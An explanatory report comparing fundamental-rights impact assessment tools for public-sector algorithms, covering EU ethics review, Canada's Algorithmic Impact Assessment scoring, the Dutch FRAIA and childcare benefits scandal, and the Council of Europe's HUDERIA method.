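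A single tool based on both fundamental rights and the principles of AI ethics could reduce this problem. Casaburo and her co-authors developed one in the ALIGNER project for police forces that want to use AI. An assessment made with such a tool is unlikely to omit either subject entirely. But police officers may lose track of which answers concern the law and which concern good practice, and this confusion is Mantelero's first objection to ethics guidelines. Two separate questionnaires that the same people discuss at the same meeting seem better.

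### Systems without a settled use

Researchers often have to assess a system before they know how it will work or how people will use it. When universities apply for funding to build a robot that talks with children in schools, they may not have decided whether it will choose from scripted lines or compose its own replies. They may not know whether schools will use it for an hour a week or leave children alone with it every afternoon. Exposure is especially hard to rate because it is a share of a population that nobody has identified yet.

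Mantelero proposes examining possible scenarios of use together with the main features of the system in each. For the children with speech impairments, the probability that the robot misunderstands them may be the same in every scenario. If the robot gives one optional lesson a week with a teacher in the room, the harm is minor and the teacher can easily correct it. But if a school short of teachers relies on the robot for reading lessons, the same fault could set these children back by a year. The team would rate gravity and effort low in the first scenario and perhaps high in the second.

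The weakness of this approach is that applicants choose the scenarios and have a reason to leave out the worst ones. Reviewers can add missing scenarios. For example, the robot's developers may imagine it being used only in schools, while an expert on consumer products may ask what will happen if a company sells it to families.

Under the 2021 guide, applicants who can't identify the risks at all can instead describe how they will detect and deal with problems later, or explain why they don't need such a procedure. This is reasonable for basic research, but it may postpone the real analysis until after the experts have finished their review. In that case, the experts should require a check when the team expects to settle the design.

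Under the guide, risk assessments should include deployment and the period after it, but the European Commission's *Introduction to the Ethics Appraisal Process* places ethics checks and reviews within the lifetime of the project. Even a well-timed check therefore can't cover deployment after the project ends, and the grant may end years before a school buys the first robot.

### Partners in several countries

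Research outside the EU must comply with local law and be legal in at least one EU country. Fernandez-Ranada points out that even remote access to a server in a non-EU country counts as a transfer of personal data. If one of the three universities is outside the EU and its staff log in to view recordings of the children, the team needs a legal basis for the transfer.

Ethics review also varies within the EU. Researchers usually need approval from a national, hospital or university ethics committee. The CORDIS description of a project called SIMPLIFY reports that member states are at different stages in writing their own guidelines. *EthicAlly*, whose author heads the ethics committee of an Austrian research institution, adds that parts of Europe lack the training, support and review bodies that social scientists now need. One university might get approval for the robot trial in a few weeks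 while its partner is still looking for a committee willing to review it.

The risks may also vary by country. The robot may speak the majority language well but a regional one badly, or discuss religion in a way that parents accept in one country and resent in another. A single rating for the whole project would hide these differences. The team could rate a right separately for each country where it expects a difference, much as the Catalan cancer team did for European and non-European patients.

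### Uneven expertise and what reviewers report

Assessing the robot requires knowledge of children's rights, speech recognition and teaching. Mantelero therefore wants assessors to combine expertise in fundamental rights with knowledge of the project's scientific field. A full assessment involves at least four experts, so the Commission can choose a suitable mix, but the researchers who write the self-assessment may not include a lawyer.

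The note is only a few months old, so the useful evidence comes from other reviews. CHANGER held interviews and focus groups with people who review research ethics. It found that committees had too few resources and lacked expertise in digital and interdisciplinary subjects. The checkbox approach they had adopted from medicine also didn't capture the problems researchers face. CHANGER found a strong preference for advice during the project over purely regulatory control.

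The project then developed five alternatives, including an adviser embedded in the research team and a review that committees repeat as the work changes. Both would suit a system whose use isn't settled. Committee members tried the methods at workshops in Athens, Coimbra, Bonn and Split, and the project reports that they responded well. That is encouraging, but the report comes from the people who designed the methods and doesn't show that committees then noticed more risks.

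Bernstein and colleagues set up a panel at Stanford University to review the effects of AI research on society. The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people, possible harmful uses of the research, and unrepresentative data. In surveys and interviews, 58% of the researchers who had dealt with the panel felt that it had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to submit future projects to it. These are the researchers' own impressions, and a change in design isn't necessarily an improvement. The researchers also wanted more structured help thinking through ethical and social issues, which Mantelero's questionnaire may provide.

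### Similar projects with different conditions

Applicants can't count on equal treatment. According to the note's disclaimer, it is "quite plausible" that experts will reach different conclusions about very similar activities, including how serious the issues are and what the researchers should do about them. For example, one university might have to pay for an independent adviser while another with nearly the same proposal gets clearance without conditions.

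Some of these differences are justified. The same software for recognising emotions in speech poses different risks in a study of depression than in a police interview. A team that has described its safeguards in detail also needs fewer conditions than one that has described them vaguely. Other differences depend on who is on the panel, since a data protection lawyer and a paediatrician may well worry about different things.

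Written ratings for each right would at least show where two panels disagreed. But the Commission sends its ethics reports to the applicants, so outsiders can't readily compare them. The Commission itself could look for similar projects on which its experts imposed very different conditions.

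## Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada's federal process relies less on expert judgement than the EU's ethics review does. Officials who want to automate a decision answer an online questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA). A program turns their answers into a score, which determines the safeguards their department must adopt. A directive from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees how the federal government is run, makes the AIA compulsory. The directive took effect in April 2019, and departments had a year to comply.

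### Which decisions need an AIA

The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. They need an AIA for any system that makes an administrative decision or helps an official make one. An administrative decision is one that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether to grant a benefit, admit a traveller or investigate a person's conduct. The requirement includes systems that don't use AI, so a set of hand-written rules needs an AIA if it replaces or assists human judgement, but a program that only checks whether applicants are 18 does not.

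Canada's requirement is in some respects broader than Article 27 of the EU's AI Act. It isn't limited to a list of high-risk areas, and it covers pilots that influence decisions about real people. A federal agency that wanted to try a model like Smart Check on live applications would have to publish an AIA first.

The directive doesn't bind provinces, cities or companies. It also excludes the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes and pays child benefits, as well as the armed forces and independent officers such as the privacy commissioner. For national security systems, the government only encourages departments to comply. Systems from before April 2020 are exempt until a department significantly modifies them. Using an old model on a new group of clients counts as a significant modification, but routine retraining usually doesn't.

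### The questions and their points

The senior official in charge of the programme, usually an assistant deputy minister, is responsible for the AIA. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* recommends that a team with varied expertise fill in the AIA and involve the department's privacy office, lawyers and diversity specialists. The team completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to check that the answers match the system it has built. The department then publishes the second version in English and French.

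The current version has 65 questions that add risk points and 41 that add mitigation points.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Examples of what the questions cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automation, groups served, barriers for people with disabilities |
| System | 9 | 17 | What it can do, who developed it, who is accountable |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether officials can explain it, whether it keeps learning |
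| Decision | 1 | 8 | The type of decision |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Effects on rights, health and finances, and how long they last |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, security, bias |
| **Total risk** | **65** | **169** | |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | Whom the team consulted, and at what stage |
| De-risking and mitigation | 37 | 67 | Data quality, procedural fairness, privacy |
| **Total mitigation** | **41** | **77** | |

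The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of the questions. The team rates the impact that the decision could have on "the rights or freedoms of individuals" as little or none, moderate, high or very high. The next question uses the same scale for equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy together. The team also rates how serious it would be if the system wrongly included or overlooked someone, and reports whether it has compared the system's performance for people of different ages, genders and races.

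If the team doesn't know an answer, the Secretariat tells it to select the option with the lowest score. A few questions, such as whether the training data are biased, have an "unsure" option, but on the others, the instruction rewards teams for not knowing. For example, a team that has never looked into how long the effects of a refusal last would get fewer points than one that has found they last for years.

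### From points to an impact level

The program adds up the risk points to get the raw impact score. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, the program deducts 15% from the raw score. It then expresses the result as a percentage of the maximum raw score. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat divides these percentages into four equal bands: Level I (hardly any impact) up to 25%, Level II (moderate) up to 50%, Level III (high) up to 75%, and Level IV (very high) above 75%.

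A system with a raw score of 70 keeps that score if its mitigation score is 79%, but at 80% the score falls to 70 × 0.85 = 59.5. Whether this changes the system's impact level depends on the version of the questionnaire. The maximum raw score was 126 when Mantelero examined the questionnaire in 2024. The table uses today's percentage ranges for both versions.

| Mitigation score | Final score | With a maximum of 126 | With the current maximum of 169 |
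|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 70 | 56%, Level III | 41%, Level II |
| 80% | 59.5 | 47%, Level II | 35%, Level II |

In the current version, this system stays at Level II after the deduction. The deduction can change the level of systems closer to a boundary, and it moves any system with a raw score from 87 to 99 from Level III to Level II. For instance, a system with a raw score of 90 is at Level III if the department earns 61 of the 77 mitigation points, but at Level II if it earns 62.

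### What each level requires

Every department must test its system for bias before launch, monitor the results, consult its lawyers and tell people how they can challenge a decision. Other duties depend on the system's impact level. These are the main ones in the April 2023 text of the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*:

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
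|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review, with at least a summary published | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice that the department uses automation | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
| Human involvement | The system may decide alone | The system may decide alone | A person makes the final decision | A person makes the final decision |
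| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses, with checks that staff complete them |
| Approval | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

The government amended the directive in June 2025, but expert review and human involvement still increase with the level.

The boundary between Levels II and III is important because a person must make the final decision at Level III and above. In the example with a raw score of 90, one extra mitigation point removes this requirement. That point might come from better privacy protection, which does not help an applicant whom the system wrongly refuses.

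No impact level prohibits a system. Even at Level IV, a department can go ahead if the Treasury Board approves, whereas Mantelero would normally not allow a system that poses a high risk to rights.

Departments assign impact levels to their own systems, and Level I imposes few requirements. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine learning model that helps manage the employment insurance workload show a raw score of 30 and Level I. The department therefore didn't have to consult an outside expert or tell claimants about the model. The score may be right, but a department that underestimates a system's impact can also avoid the expert review that might have revealed the mistake.

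### Mantelero's objections

In *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, Mantelero calculates that effects on fundamental rights could account for at most 20 of the 126 points, even on the broadest reading, while data management accounted for 44. A system with the worst rating on every rights question would have got only 16% of the maximum score from those questions, which is within today's range for Level I.

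Some questions in other areas also concern rights, such as those on disability and privacy, so the figure of 20 somewhat understates the weight given to rights. Mantelero acknowledges this overlap but considers it a further fault, because it scatters rights across the questionnaire. The government has since added questions without changing the balance much. The impact area's share of the raw score has fallen from 33% in the version he assessed to 31% now, still slightly less than the data area's share. A system that scored all 52 impact points and all 8 decision points but nothing elsewhere would remain at Level II.

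Mantelero also objects that a single question covers several rights. Suppose a model for selecting benefit claims barely affects privacy but seriously disadvantages women. The team has to choose one level for equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy together. If it chooses "moderate" as a compromise, the score won't show how serious the discrimination is. The program then adds this answer to points for unrelated matters, such as who controls the data. Mantelero rejects this for the same reason he rejects averaging across rights.

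The government also does not justify the numbers. Mantelero found no evidence for the 80% threshold or the 15% deduction, and no explanation of why some questions carry more points than others. The criticism is fair, especially of the threshold, because a department that raises its mitigation score from zero to 79% gets no credit, while one more percentage point triggers the deduction and may lower its impact level.

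One of his examples is less convincing. He thought it contradictory that serving vulnerable clients added 3 points while creating or worsening barriers for people with disabilities added 4, since disability is a kind of vulnerability. But the first answer describes the clients and the second describes harm to them, so a higher score for the second is reasonable.

He also points out that the tool measures how much a decision matters in general. A decision about free healthcare affects the right to health even if the algorithm works perfectly, whereas a FRIA assesses unjustified harm, such as a refusal caused by bias. The 2025 question about people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks partly addresses this objection.

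Mantelero praises one part of the questionnaire. Near the beginning, the team must report whether it considered non-automated alternatives and, if so, why it preferred automation. It must also describe what would happen without the system. These questions are close to his Question Zero, which Article 27 omits. However, a department can answer that it considered no alternatives and still proceed with the system.

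### What a crude score is good for

A fixed formula always produces the same level from the same answers, so teams can't misread a matrix, as some of the Catalan teams apparently did. Two teams may still disagree about whether an impact is "moderate" or "high", but the formula won't add further differences.

The assessment also requires few resources. The front page of an older online version, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, gives a minimum completion time of 35 minutes for around 80 questions. The current version has 106 questions, and collecting the information will take a team much longer than 35 minutes. But the team can get a result without a panel of human rights lawyers, and other governments can adapt the software for free.

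The tool's greatest strength is probably its link to specific duties. Completing the six elements of Article 27 gives a team no guidance on what to do next, whereas a Canadian team that reaches Level III knows it needs an outside expert, a human decision-maker and the approval of the head of the department. Anyone can then read the published AIA and check whether the department has done these things.

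The assessment works only if the answers are honest and well informed. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the federal register of AI systems, notes that how well impact assessments work depends on institutional incentives and on how people carry out the assessments. The department that wants the system answers the questions, and a higher score gives it more work. The Secretariat oversees compliance and offers help.

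### The published assessments

*The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*, an article by researchers in The Conversation, reported that departments had published only 18 AIAs. The Government of Canada released at least four between November 2024 and November 2025. They cover a border agency app that uses facial recognition for remote reporting, inspections of employers of temporary foreign workers, facial recognition for passports, and applications to extend study permits.

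Eighteen is a small number for 97 institutions, but it doesn't show how many departments have broken the rules, because some may not automate any decisions that the directive covers. The immigration department had published more AIAs than any other, and it reported in *CIMM* (2023), its reply to a parliamentary question, that nobody had found it in breach of the directive. The refugee board had done none, but it also reported that it bought no services from AI companies. An outsider would need a full list of automated decisions to find missing assessments. The researchers also argued for a public register of AI systems.

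The government has published an early version of an AI register. According to the OECD, officials compiled it from AIAs and other sources, including replies to freedom of information requests and parliamentary questions. Researchers can now ask a department why a particular system has no AIA, though a missing AIA isn't necessarily a violation, since the directive doesn't cover an AI system that, for example, only filters spam.

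A published AIA doesn't always explain much. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examined one for a tool that analyses employee reviews and found little explanation of why the tool might cause harm. It criticised subjective yes-or-no questions that left no room to elaborate, such as whether the stakes of the decision were very high. Mantelero also found that question too open to interpretation, and it no longer appears in the 2025 text. Many answers are now followed by a request to describe the risks and safeguards. However, the program calculates the score in the user's browser as soon as the team finishes, so the team loses no points for a vague explanation.

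The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the Secretariat's team calls the AIA a work in progress. Some complaints have led to changes, or at least to proposals. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists the reasons for automation and the timing of an AIA's release among the challenges. People the Secretariat consulted during that review asked for a public register, better assessments and more attention to human rights. The register now exists, and teams answering the AIA's question about rights and freedoms are asked to name the human rights frameworks they used. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft, proposes testing systems for human rights infringements. Departments would also have to record complaints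 and cases where staff overrule a system, and use these records to correct problems. The experts who review a system would also review its AIA.

It is harder to tell whether AIAs have changed the systems themselves. Departments only have to publish the final version, which describes the system just before launch. If a team found at the design stage that its model disadvantaged older applicants and removed a variable to fix this, readers might see only a reassuring answer about bias. They could trace such improvements if departments also published the first version.

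## The Dutch government's Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment

Utrecht University developed the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA, or IAMA in Dutch) for the Dutch interior ministry, which published it in 2021, three years before the AI Act introduced the similarly named FRIA. Officials who use it answer a long questionnaire. A mixed team discusses the questions and writes down its reasoning, and the people in charge decide whether to go ahead, without an automatically calculated score.

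### The childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit to parents in advance and checks their claims. It wrongly accused parents of fraud when many had made only small mistakes, such as leaving out a signature. It demanded the whole benefit back, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, and many families fell deep into debt. A risk model helped select claims for checking, and one of its factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found the tax authority's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

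Parents could appeal, but for years appeals rarely helped. Until October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, held that the law required full repayment even after a minor error. Testing the model's accuracy would not have revealed this part of the problem, because the harm depended on how officials and judges treated the people the model selected.

Utrecht University worked on the FRAIA in 2020 and 2021, while the scandal was bringing down the government. Four public bodies, including the tax authority, tried it out in early 2021, according to *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024).

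### From the purpose to the rights

*Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022), the English edition from the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations, has four parts. In the first, the team explains why it wants an algorithm. It has to describe the problem, say why a non-digital solution wouldn't do, and set a concrete objective. For example, "protection of national security" is too vague, but charting signs of terrorism risk at particular locations is specific enough.

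Some answers to the assessment's questions should end the project. If the algorithm is likely to affect fundamental rights and has no adequate legal basis, the organisation can't use it. The same applies if nobody can say who is responsible for what. The team should also plan how to withdraw the algorithm later, because an organisation that has spent a lot on a project may feel that it has to continue.

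The second part covers the data and the algorithm. The ministry warns that a model can learn the wrong thing even from good data. One model seemed to distinguish huskies from wolves, but it had learned to recognise grass and snow in the background of the photographs. The third part covers how staff will use the results, including whether they will trust a computer's answer too readily and how the organisation will monitor the algorithm.

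The ministry lists 16 roles that may take part in the discussion. The project leader, a lawyer and someone who knows the policy area take part throughout, while others join for particular questions. A citizen panel or interest group can optionally help define the objectives.

### Seven steps for each right

The fourth part is a "fundamental rights roadmap" with seven steps. The team first identifies the rights at stake, using a list divided into four groups: rights of the person, freedoms, equality, and procedural rights. The team must always consider equal treatment, data protection, and good administration, because algorithms affect these most often.

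In the second step, the team looks for specific legislation. If a law regulates the right in full, as the GDPR does for data protection, the team applies that law and skips the remaining steps for that right.

The third step is to judge how seriously the algorithm interferes with the right. This depends on how far the algorithm restricts the right and which aspect it affects. Each right has a core, the values it exists to protect, such as personal autonomy and dignity for privacy. In the ministry's example of freedom of movement during the Covid-19 pandemic, a full lockdown enforced with fines is a serious interference (red), a ban on meetings is medium (yellow), and a duty to give notice of an event is light (green).

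The team then states its objectives (step 4) and asks whether the algorithm would achieve them (step 5), whether it is necessary (step 6), and whether the objectives justify the interference (step 7). The colour determines how strict these tests are.

| Test | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| General standard | Compelling reasons | Due diligence | No special due diligence |
| Effectiveness | Rigorous investigation; many expected errors may rule the algorithm out | Some additional evidence | Least evidence |
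| Necessity | Doubts that safeguards can't remove are a very good reason not to proceed | The same, though the team may investigate less rigorously | More freedom to choose between tools |
| Balance | Only weighty objectives can justify the interference | Less weighty objectives may be enough | Less weighty objectives may be enough |

A red rating can lead to a ban on an algorithm, but doesn't require one. In the ministry's fictitious example, an algorithm looks for social security fraud and causes officials to check some groups sooner than others. The risk of indirect discrimination by national origin is rated red. The algorithm is effective and, with safeguards, necessary, but it fails the last step because the stigma for the affected group outweighs the benefits.

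The same example codes the right to an effective remedy green because people can appeal and receive an explanation, although they may find it harder to know what to contest. This seems generous after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the parents could also appeal. A team should therefore also find out whether people understand the decisions and how often their appeals succeed.

The ministry accepts that no colour is objectively right and asks teams to explain their choice. A mistake affects the rest of the assessment, because a team that wrongly chooses green will also demand less evidence that the algorithm works.

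### Fifteen pilots

In 2023 the ministry commissioned pilots to promote the tool and collect feedback. Utrecht University supervised eight, and the Rijks ICT Gilde, a group of government IT specialists, supervised seven. The participants were seven municipalities (The Hague took part twice), two provinces, the tax authority, the military police, the education inspectorate, the government's digital services agency and the Open State Foundation. The foundation's pilot was unfinished when the evaluation appeared. The ministry first invited only municipalities, but too few applied.

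The standard format took five hours: two two-hour sessions on the first three parts and one hour on the rights. Between three and twenty people attended each session, though Straatman and colleagues recommend four to eight. The sessions would therefore take a team of six 30 working hours in total, not counting preparation, follow-up and the work of the two or three supervisors. Five hours was ample for many cases, but in others the team could only make a first estimate of the risks and list what it still had to investigate.

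Participants often found it hard to tell whether their software counted as an algorithm or affected any rights, and wanted a short preliminary test. They didn't always know when they had answered a question adequately or how public values differed from fundamental rights. Most organisations said the questions overlapped with those in a DPIA. Outside developers helped explain how the algorithms worked, but several said the sessions took a lot of time, which they would have to bill to the client.

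Many participants wanted help judging how seriously an algorithm affected a right. In some pilots, the supervisors studied the case before the last session to make sure the group identified the correct rights. The pilots therefore don't show that an ordinary team could identify those rights alone in an hour.

Participants were generally positive, including those who had been sceptical. One organisation said the discussion had revealed problems it needed to act on, even outside the project. Some teams found no infringement of rights but discovered ethical problems serious enough to raise with the people responsible.

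It is less clear what the teams changed in their algorithms. Straatman and colleagues describe no specific redesign or cancellation, and Utrecht University normally had no access to the completed assessments. Almost all the algorithms were already developed or in use, which left less room for change. The organisations had also volunteered and chosen their own cases, so they were less likely to submit a controversial algorithm. Although the pilots provide good evidence that officials find the discussion useful, the evidence that it protects the people affected is weak.

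### What officials wrote down

In a later study for the ministry, Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026), of the consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners, examined ten completed assessments. Dozens of organisations were invited to take part, but only five supplied documents. The researchers checked whether each answer addressed the question and gave reasons, but they couldn't check whether it was true.

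| Part | Complete | Sufficient | Incomplete | Could not be judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Why | 54% | 14% | 27% | 5% |
| 2. Data and algorithm | 37% | 18% | 39% | 7% |
| 3. Use | 57% | 19% | 18% | 6% |
| 4. Rights | 46% | 11% | 35% | 7% |

Four of the ten assessments were of high quality, while the other six contained many incomplete or irrelevant answers. In the best ones, teams named the rights and the relevant legal provisions, took the viewpoint of the people affected, gave evidence that the algorithm worked and considered solutions without technology. The weaker ones often answered in a few words without giving reasons. For example, several teams replied "very open" when asked how open they could be about the algorithm.

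Three of the ten teams didn't make clear what problem the algorithm was supposed to solve. This also undermines the rights part of the assessment, because nobody can judge whether an algorithm is necessary without knowing what it is for. Some organisations said the question came too late because the algorithm already existed.

Teams also tended to describe effects from their own organisation's point of view. A benefits office, for instance, might write that a model speeds up its work without considering how a wrong result would affect a family waiting for money. This is a serious fault in a rights assessment, and adding more specialists from the same office may not correct it.

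The organisations' six privacy assessments were more consistent, ranging from reasonable to excellent. Officials have had years of practice with these, so their rights assessments may also improve with practice. Blijden and colleagues add that a poor document doesn't prove the discussion was poor, and every organisation said the tool had helped to start an ethical conversation. But an auditor who reads the document later can't tell from it everything that people discussed.

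### The 2026 version and its legal status

The ministry published a new version, *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026), in February 2026, just as the study was being completed. The main document is now 52 pages, down from 99, and the explanations have moved to a separate document. The new version has more questions, 68 before the closing part compared with 57 in the whole first version, but a team can skip up to 13 of them.

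The rights part now relies more on legal research. A project leader, a data scientist and a lawyer form the core of a team of four to seven people. Between sessions, the lawyer looks for legislation and court decisions that apply to the case. If these don't settle the matter, the team goes on to classify the interference as serious, medium or light and to test effectiveness and necessity. This should help officials, who no longer have to work out in an hour questions that courts may already have decided.

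If the algorithm isn't reasonable given its effectiveness, the alternatives and the seriousness of the interference, the team must go "back to the drawing board". Otherwise, the team records the residual risks and weighs all the interests in a new fifth part. A senior official or politician then decides whether to accept those risks.

Gerards and colleagues mark the questions that correspond to Article 27 of the AI Act. The tool also covers algorithms that don't use AI, such as fixed rules for selecting benefit claims. The tool is harder to apply to generative AI, because the buyer usually can't find out what training data the supplier used, and a general-purpose system may have no single purpose to assess.

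The FRAIA isn't compulsory. In 2022 the lower house of parliament passed a motion asking the government to require such assessments before public bodies use algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them. Another motion followed in 2023 for high-risk algorithms in central government. But motions don't change the law. The ministry recommends the tool, and before the new version came out it was still exploring whether to make rights assessments more binding for certain algorithms.

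Once Article 27 applies, Dutch public bodies will have to do an assessment, but they won't necessarily have to use this tool. *Impact Assessment Human Rights and Algorithms (IAMA)* (2026), a notice from Dialogic, the consultancy that worked on the update with Utrecht University, presents the new version as a way to meet the duty. Dutch deployers should be able to reuse many of their answers in the European Commission's template.

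### Probability, proportionality and public values

Mantelero criticises the Dutch tool in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, partly because it ignores the probability of harm. The colour depends on how important the affected aspect of the right is and how severely the algorithm restricts it. A fraud model that wrongly flags 2 in every 1,000 applicants could therefore get the same colour as one that wrongly flags 150, if the consequences for each person are the same.

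The team does consider the error rate later, when it asks whether the algorithm is effective. But there it uses the rate to judge how well the algorithm serves the organisation, and a model can catch enough fraud to seem effective while harming many innocent people. In the 2026 version, the team identifies which rights the algorithm will "realistically" affect, so it can discard remote possibilities, but there is still no separate scale for how likely the remaining ones are.

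Mantelero also objects to trading technical effectiveness against rights. In the Dutch method, a light interference with rights may be acceptable even if the algorithm brings only a small improvement, while a serious one requires strong evidence that the algorithm works. He would consider any such justification only after rating the harm.

This objection has a good answer, which is that courts decide rights cases by proportionality. When a government restricts a right that isn't absolute, European judges ask whether the measure can achieve a legitimate aim, whether a milder one would do, and whether the result is fair to those affected. Effectiveness matters because a useless algorithm can't justify even a small intrusion. The roadmap follows this reasoning closely and grades the seriousness of the interference before considering the benefits. The childcare benefits scandal also supports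 this approach, since parents suffered partly because officials and judges thought the law left no room for proportionality.

The reply is less convincing for probability, because a court usually examines a restriction that has already happened to someone, whereas a team working before launch has to predict how many people the algorithm will harm. Judges also hear from the person affected and have no stake in the project. Officials weighing their own algorithm's benefits against other people's rights have neither advantage, and the completed assessments suggest that they easily adopt the organisation's point of view.

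Mantelero also criticises the tool for placing rights beside other public values. In the first part of the original version, the team lists the values that favour the algorithm and those that may suffer. These values include both fundamental rights and the efficient use of resources. One of the ministry's sample objectives is to cut the equivalent of four full-time jobs. A team could conclude that this saving outweighs some unequal treatment without asking whether the law allows such a trade-off.

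Courts also weigh rights against public interests, but a right has a legal status that a savings target lacks, and the government must justify restricting a right. The 2026 version partly accounts for this difference by putting equality law and court decisions before the general balancing. In the closing part, however, cost savings, efficiency, privacy and environmental effects are still weighed together, and Gerards and colleagues concede that nobody can compare them entirely rationally.

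## The Council of Europe's HUDERIA and UNESCO's ethical impact assessment

The Dutch and Canadian governments wrote their tools for their own officials, but international organisations have to write for countries with very different laws and budgets. Two of them have published methods that any government or company may use. They are the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture.

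The Council of Europe's method is called HUDERIA, short for human rights, democracy and rule of law impact assessment. Assessors consider harm to democratic and legal institutions as well as to people's rights.

### A treaty that is not yet in force

HUDERIA accompanies the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe describes as the first international treaty meant to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention opened for signature in September 2024 and has 21 signatories, including the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists Canada and Japan as signing in February 2025 and Albania in June 2026. It doesn't list France, Germany or Italy, which take part only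 through the EU's signature.

Signatories must also ratify the convention before it binds them. According to Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first ever international legally binding AI*, the convention enters into force three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and as of December still appears to be the only signatory to have done so. Since the EU isn't a member state, at least four more ratifications are needed, three of them from member states.

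Parties to the convention will have to meet its basic requirements for managing the risks of AI, but they won't have to use HUDERIA to do so. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) has no legal effect and isn't an official aid to interpreting the convention, so using HUDERIA wouldn't prove that a government had complied.

An earlier version of HUDERIA is easy to confuse with the current one. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, submitted its *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* to the Council of Europe in September 2021. A Council of Europe committee then developed its own text and adopted it in November 2024. According to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* overview page, the organisation's Committee of Ministers approved this methodology in February 2025 and a set of supporting checklists a year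 later. Mantelero published his criticism of HUDERIA in August 2024, so it concerns the Turing Institute's proposal.

### The four parts of the adopted method

Suppose a city uses HUDERIA to assess a model that selects benefit claims for investigation. In the first part, called context-based risk analysis, the team describes the system and the people it may affect. It then looks for risk factors, which are conditions that make harm more likely but don't necessarily cause it. Examples are a history of discrimination in the benefits office, gaps in the training data, and caseworkers who don't understand the scores.

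The team next maps possible harms using a list of 17 areas of concern, including privacy, property, children, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Another list gives the areas likely to matter in each sector. The seven for public benefits include equality, social security and children, but not the administration of justice or the rule of law, even though Dutch parents' appeals failed for years in the childcare benefits scandal. The Council of Europe calls the lists illustrative, and the city should treat them that way.

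This part ends with triage. If the model is unlikely to have a significant effect, the team can stop the assessment. It can also conclude that the city shouldn't use the model at all. To decide, the team answers six "zero questions", which cover:

- whether existing methods would solve the problem better, and how much risk AI would add
- whether the system will meet the city's needs
- whether its effects will be fair to different groups
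- whether the data are good enough
- whether the city has the staff and money to manage the risks
- whether someone could misuse the system

These questions are more detailed than Mantelero's Question Zero. They are meant to help the team judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks, which is difficult while it has only a first estimate of the risks. The Council of Europe suggests returning to them in the last part, when the team knows more.

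The second part, stakeholder engagement, is optional. Before consulting anyone, team members consider how their own education, income and position limit what they notice. This reflection might have helped the Dutch officials who saw only their own organisation's point of view. But a team that realises none of its members has lived on benefits still has to ask someone who has. The Council of Europe planned to write detailed guidance on consultation in 2026.

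The third part is a closer risk and impact assessment, mainly for systems that may pose significant risks. The team works out how each harm could occur and then considers four variables:

| Variable | What the team considers |
|---|---|
| Scale | How serious the harm is, especially for vulnerable people |
| Scope | How many people it affects and for how long |
| Reversibility | How far people can return to their earlier situation, and with how much effort |
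| Probability | How likely the harm is |

When assessing scope, the team also considers the combined effect of several systems. For example, a family might cope if one agency wrongly delayed a payment, but not if three agencies with similar models did so in the same month.

In the last part, the team draws up a mitigation plan. The plan should avoid harm where possible, then reduce it, then restore people to their earlier situation, and compensate them only if nothing else works. HUDERIA clearly puts prevention first, while the wording of Article 27 leaves it unclear whether prevention takes priority. The plan also names who is responsible for each measure and explains how people can seek a remedy. The team reviews the plan until the city retires the system.

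In June 2025 the Council of Europe launched an online academy and platform for applying the HUDERIA method, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe launched HUDERIA Methodology for risk and impact assessment*.

### The score in the 2021 proposal

The Turing Institute had proposed a numerical score. According to *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, assessors would give each harm up to 6 points for severity, based on its gravity and the number of people affected, and up to 4 for likelihood, then add the two. A harm with 6 points for severity and 2 for likelihood would score 8, the same as a harm with 4 points for each.

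The institute gave severity more weight because it considered severity the main factor in risks to human rights. Mantelero objects that the institute didn't explain how it chose this ratio. He also finds that the matrix for converting scores into risk levels has no place for a severity score of 2 and very little room for medium risks.

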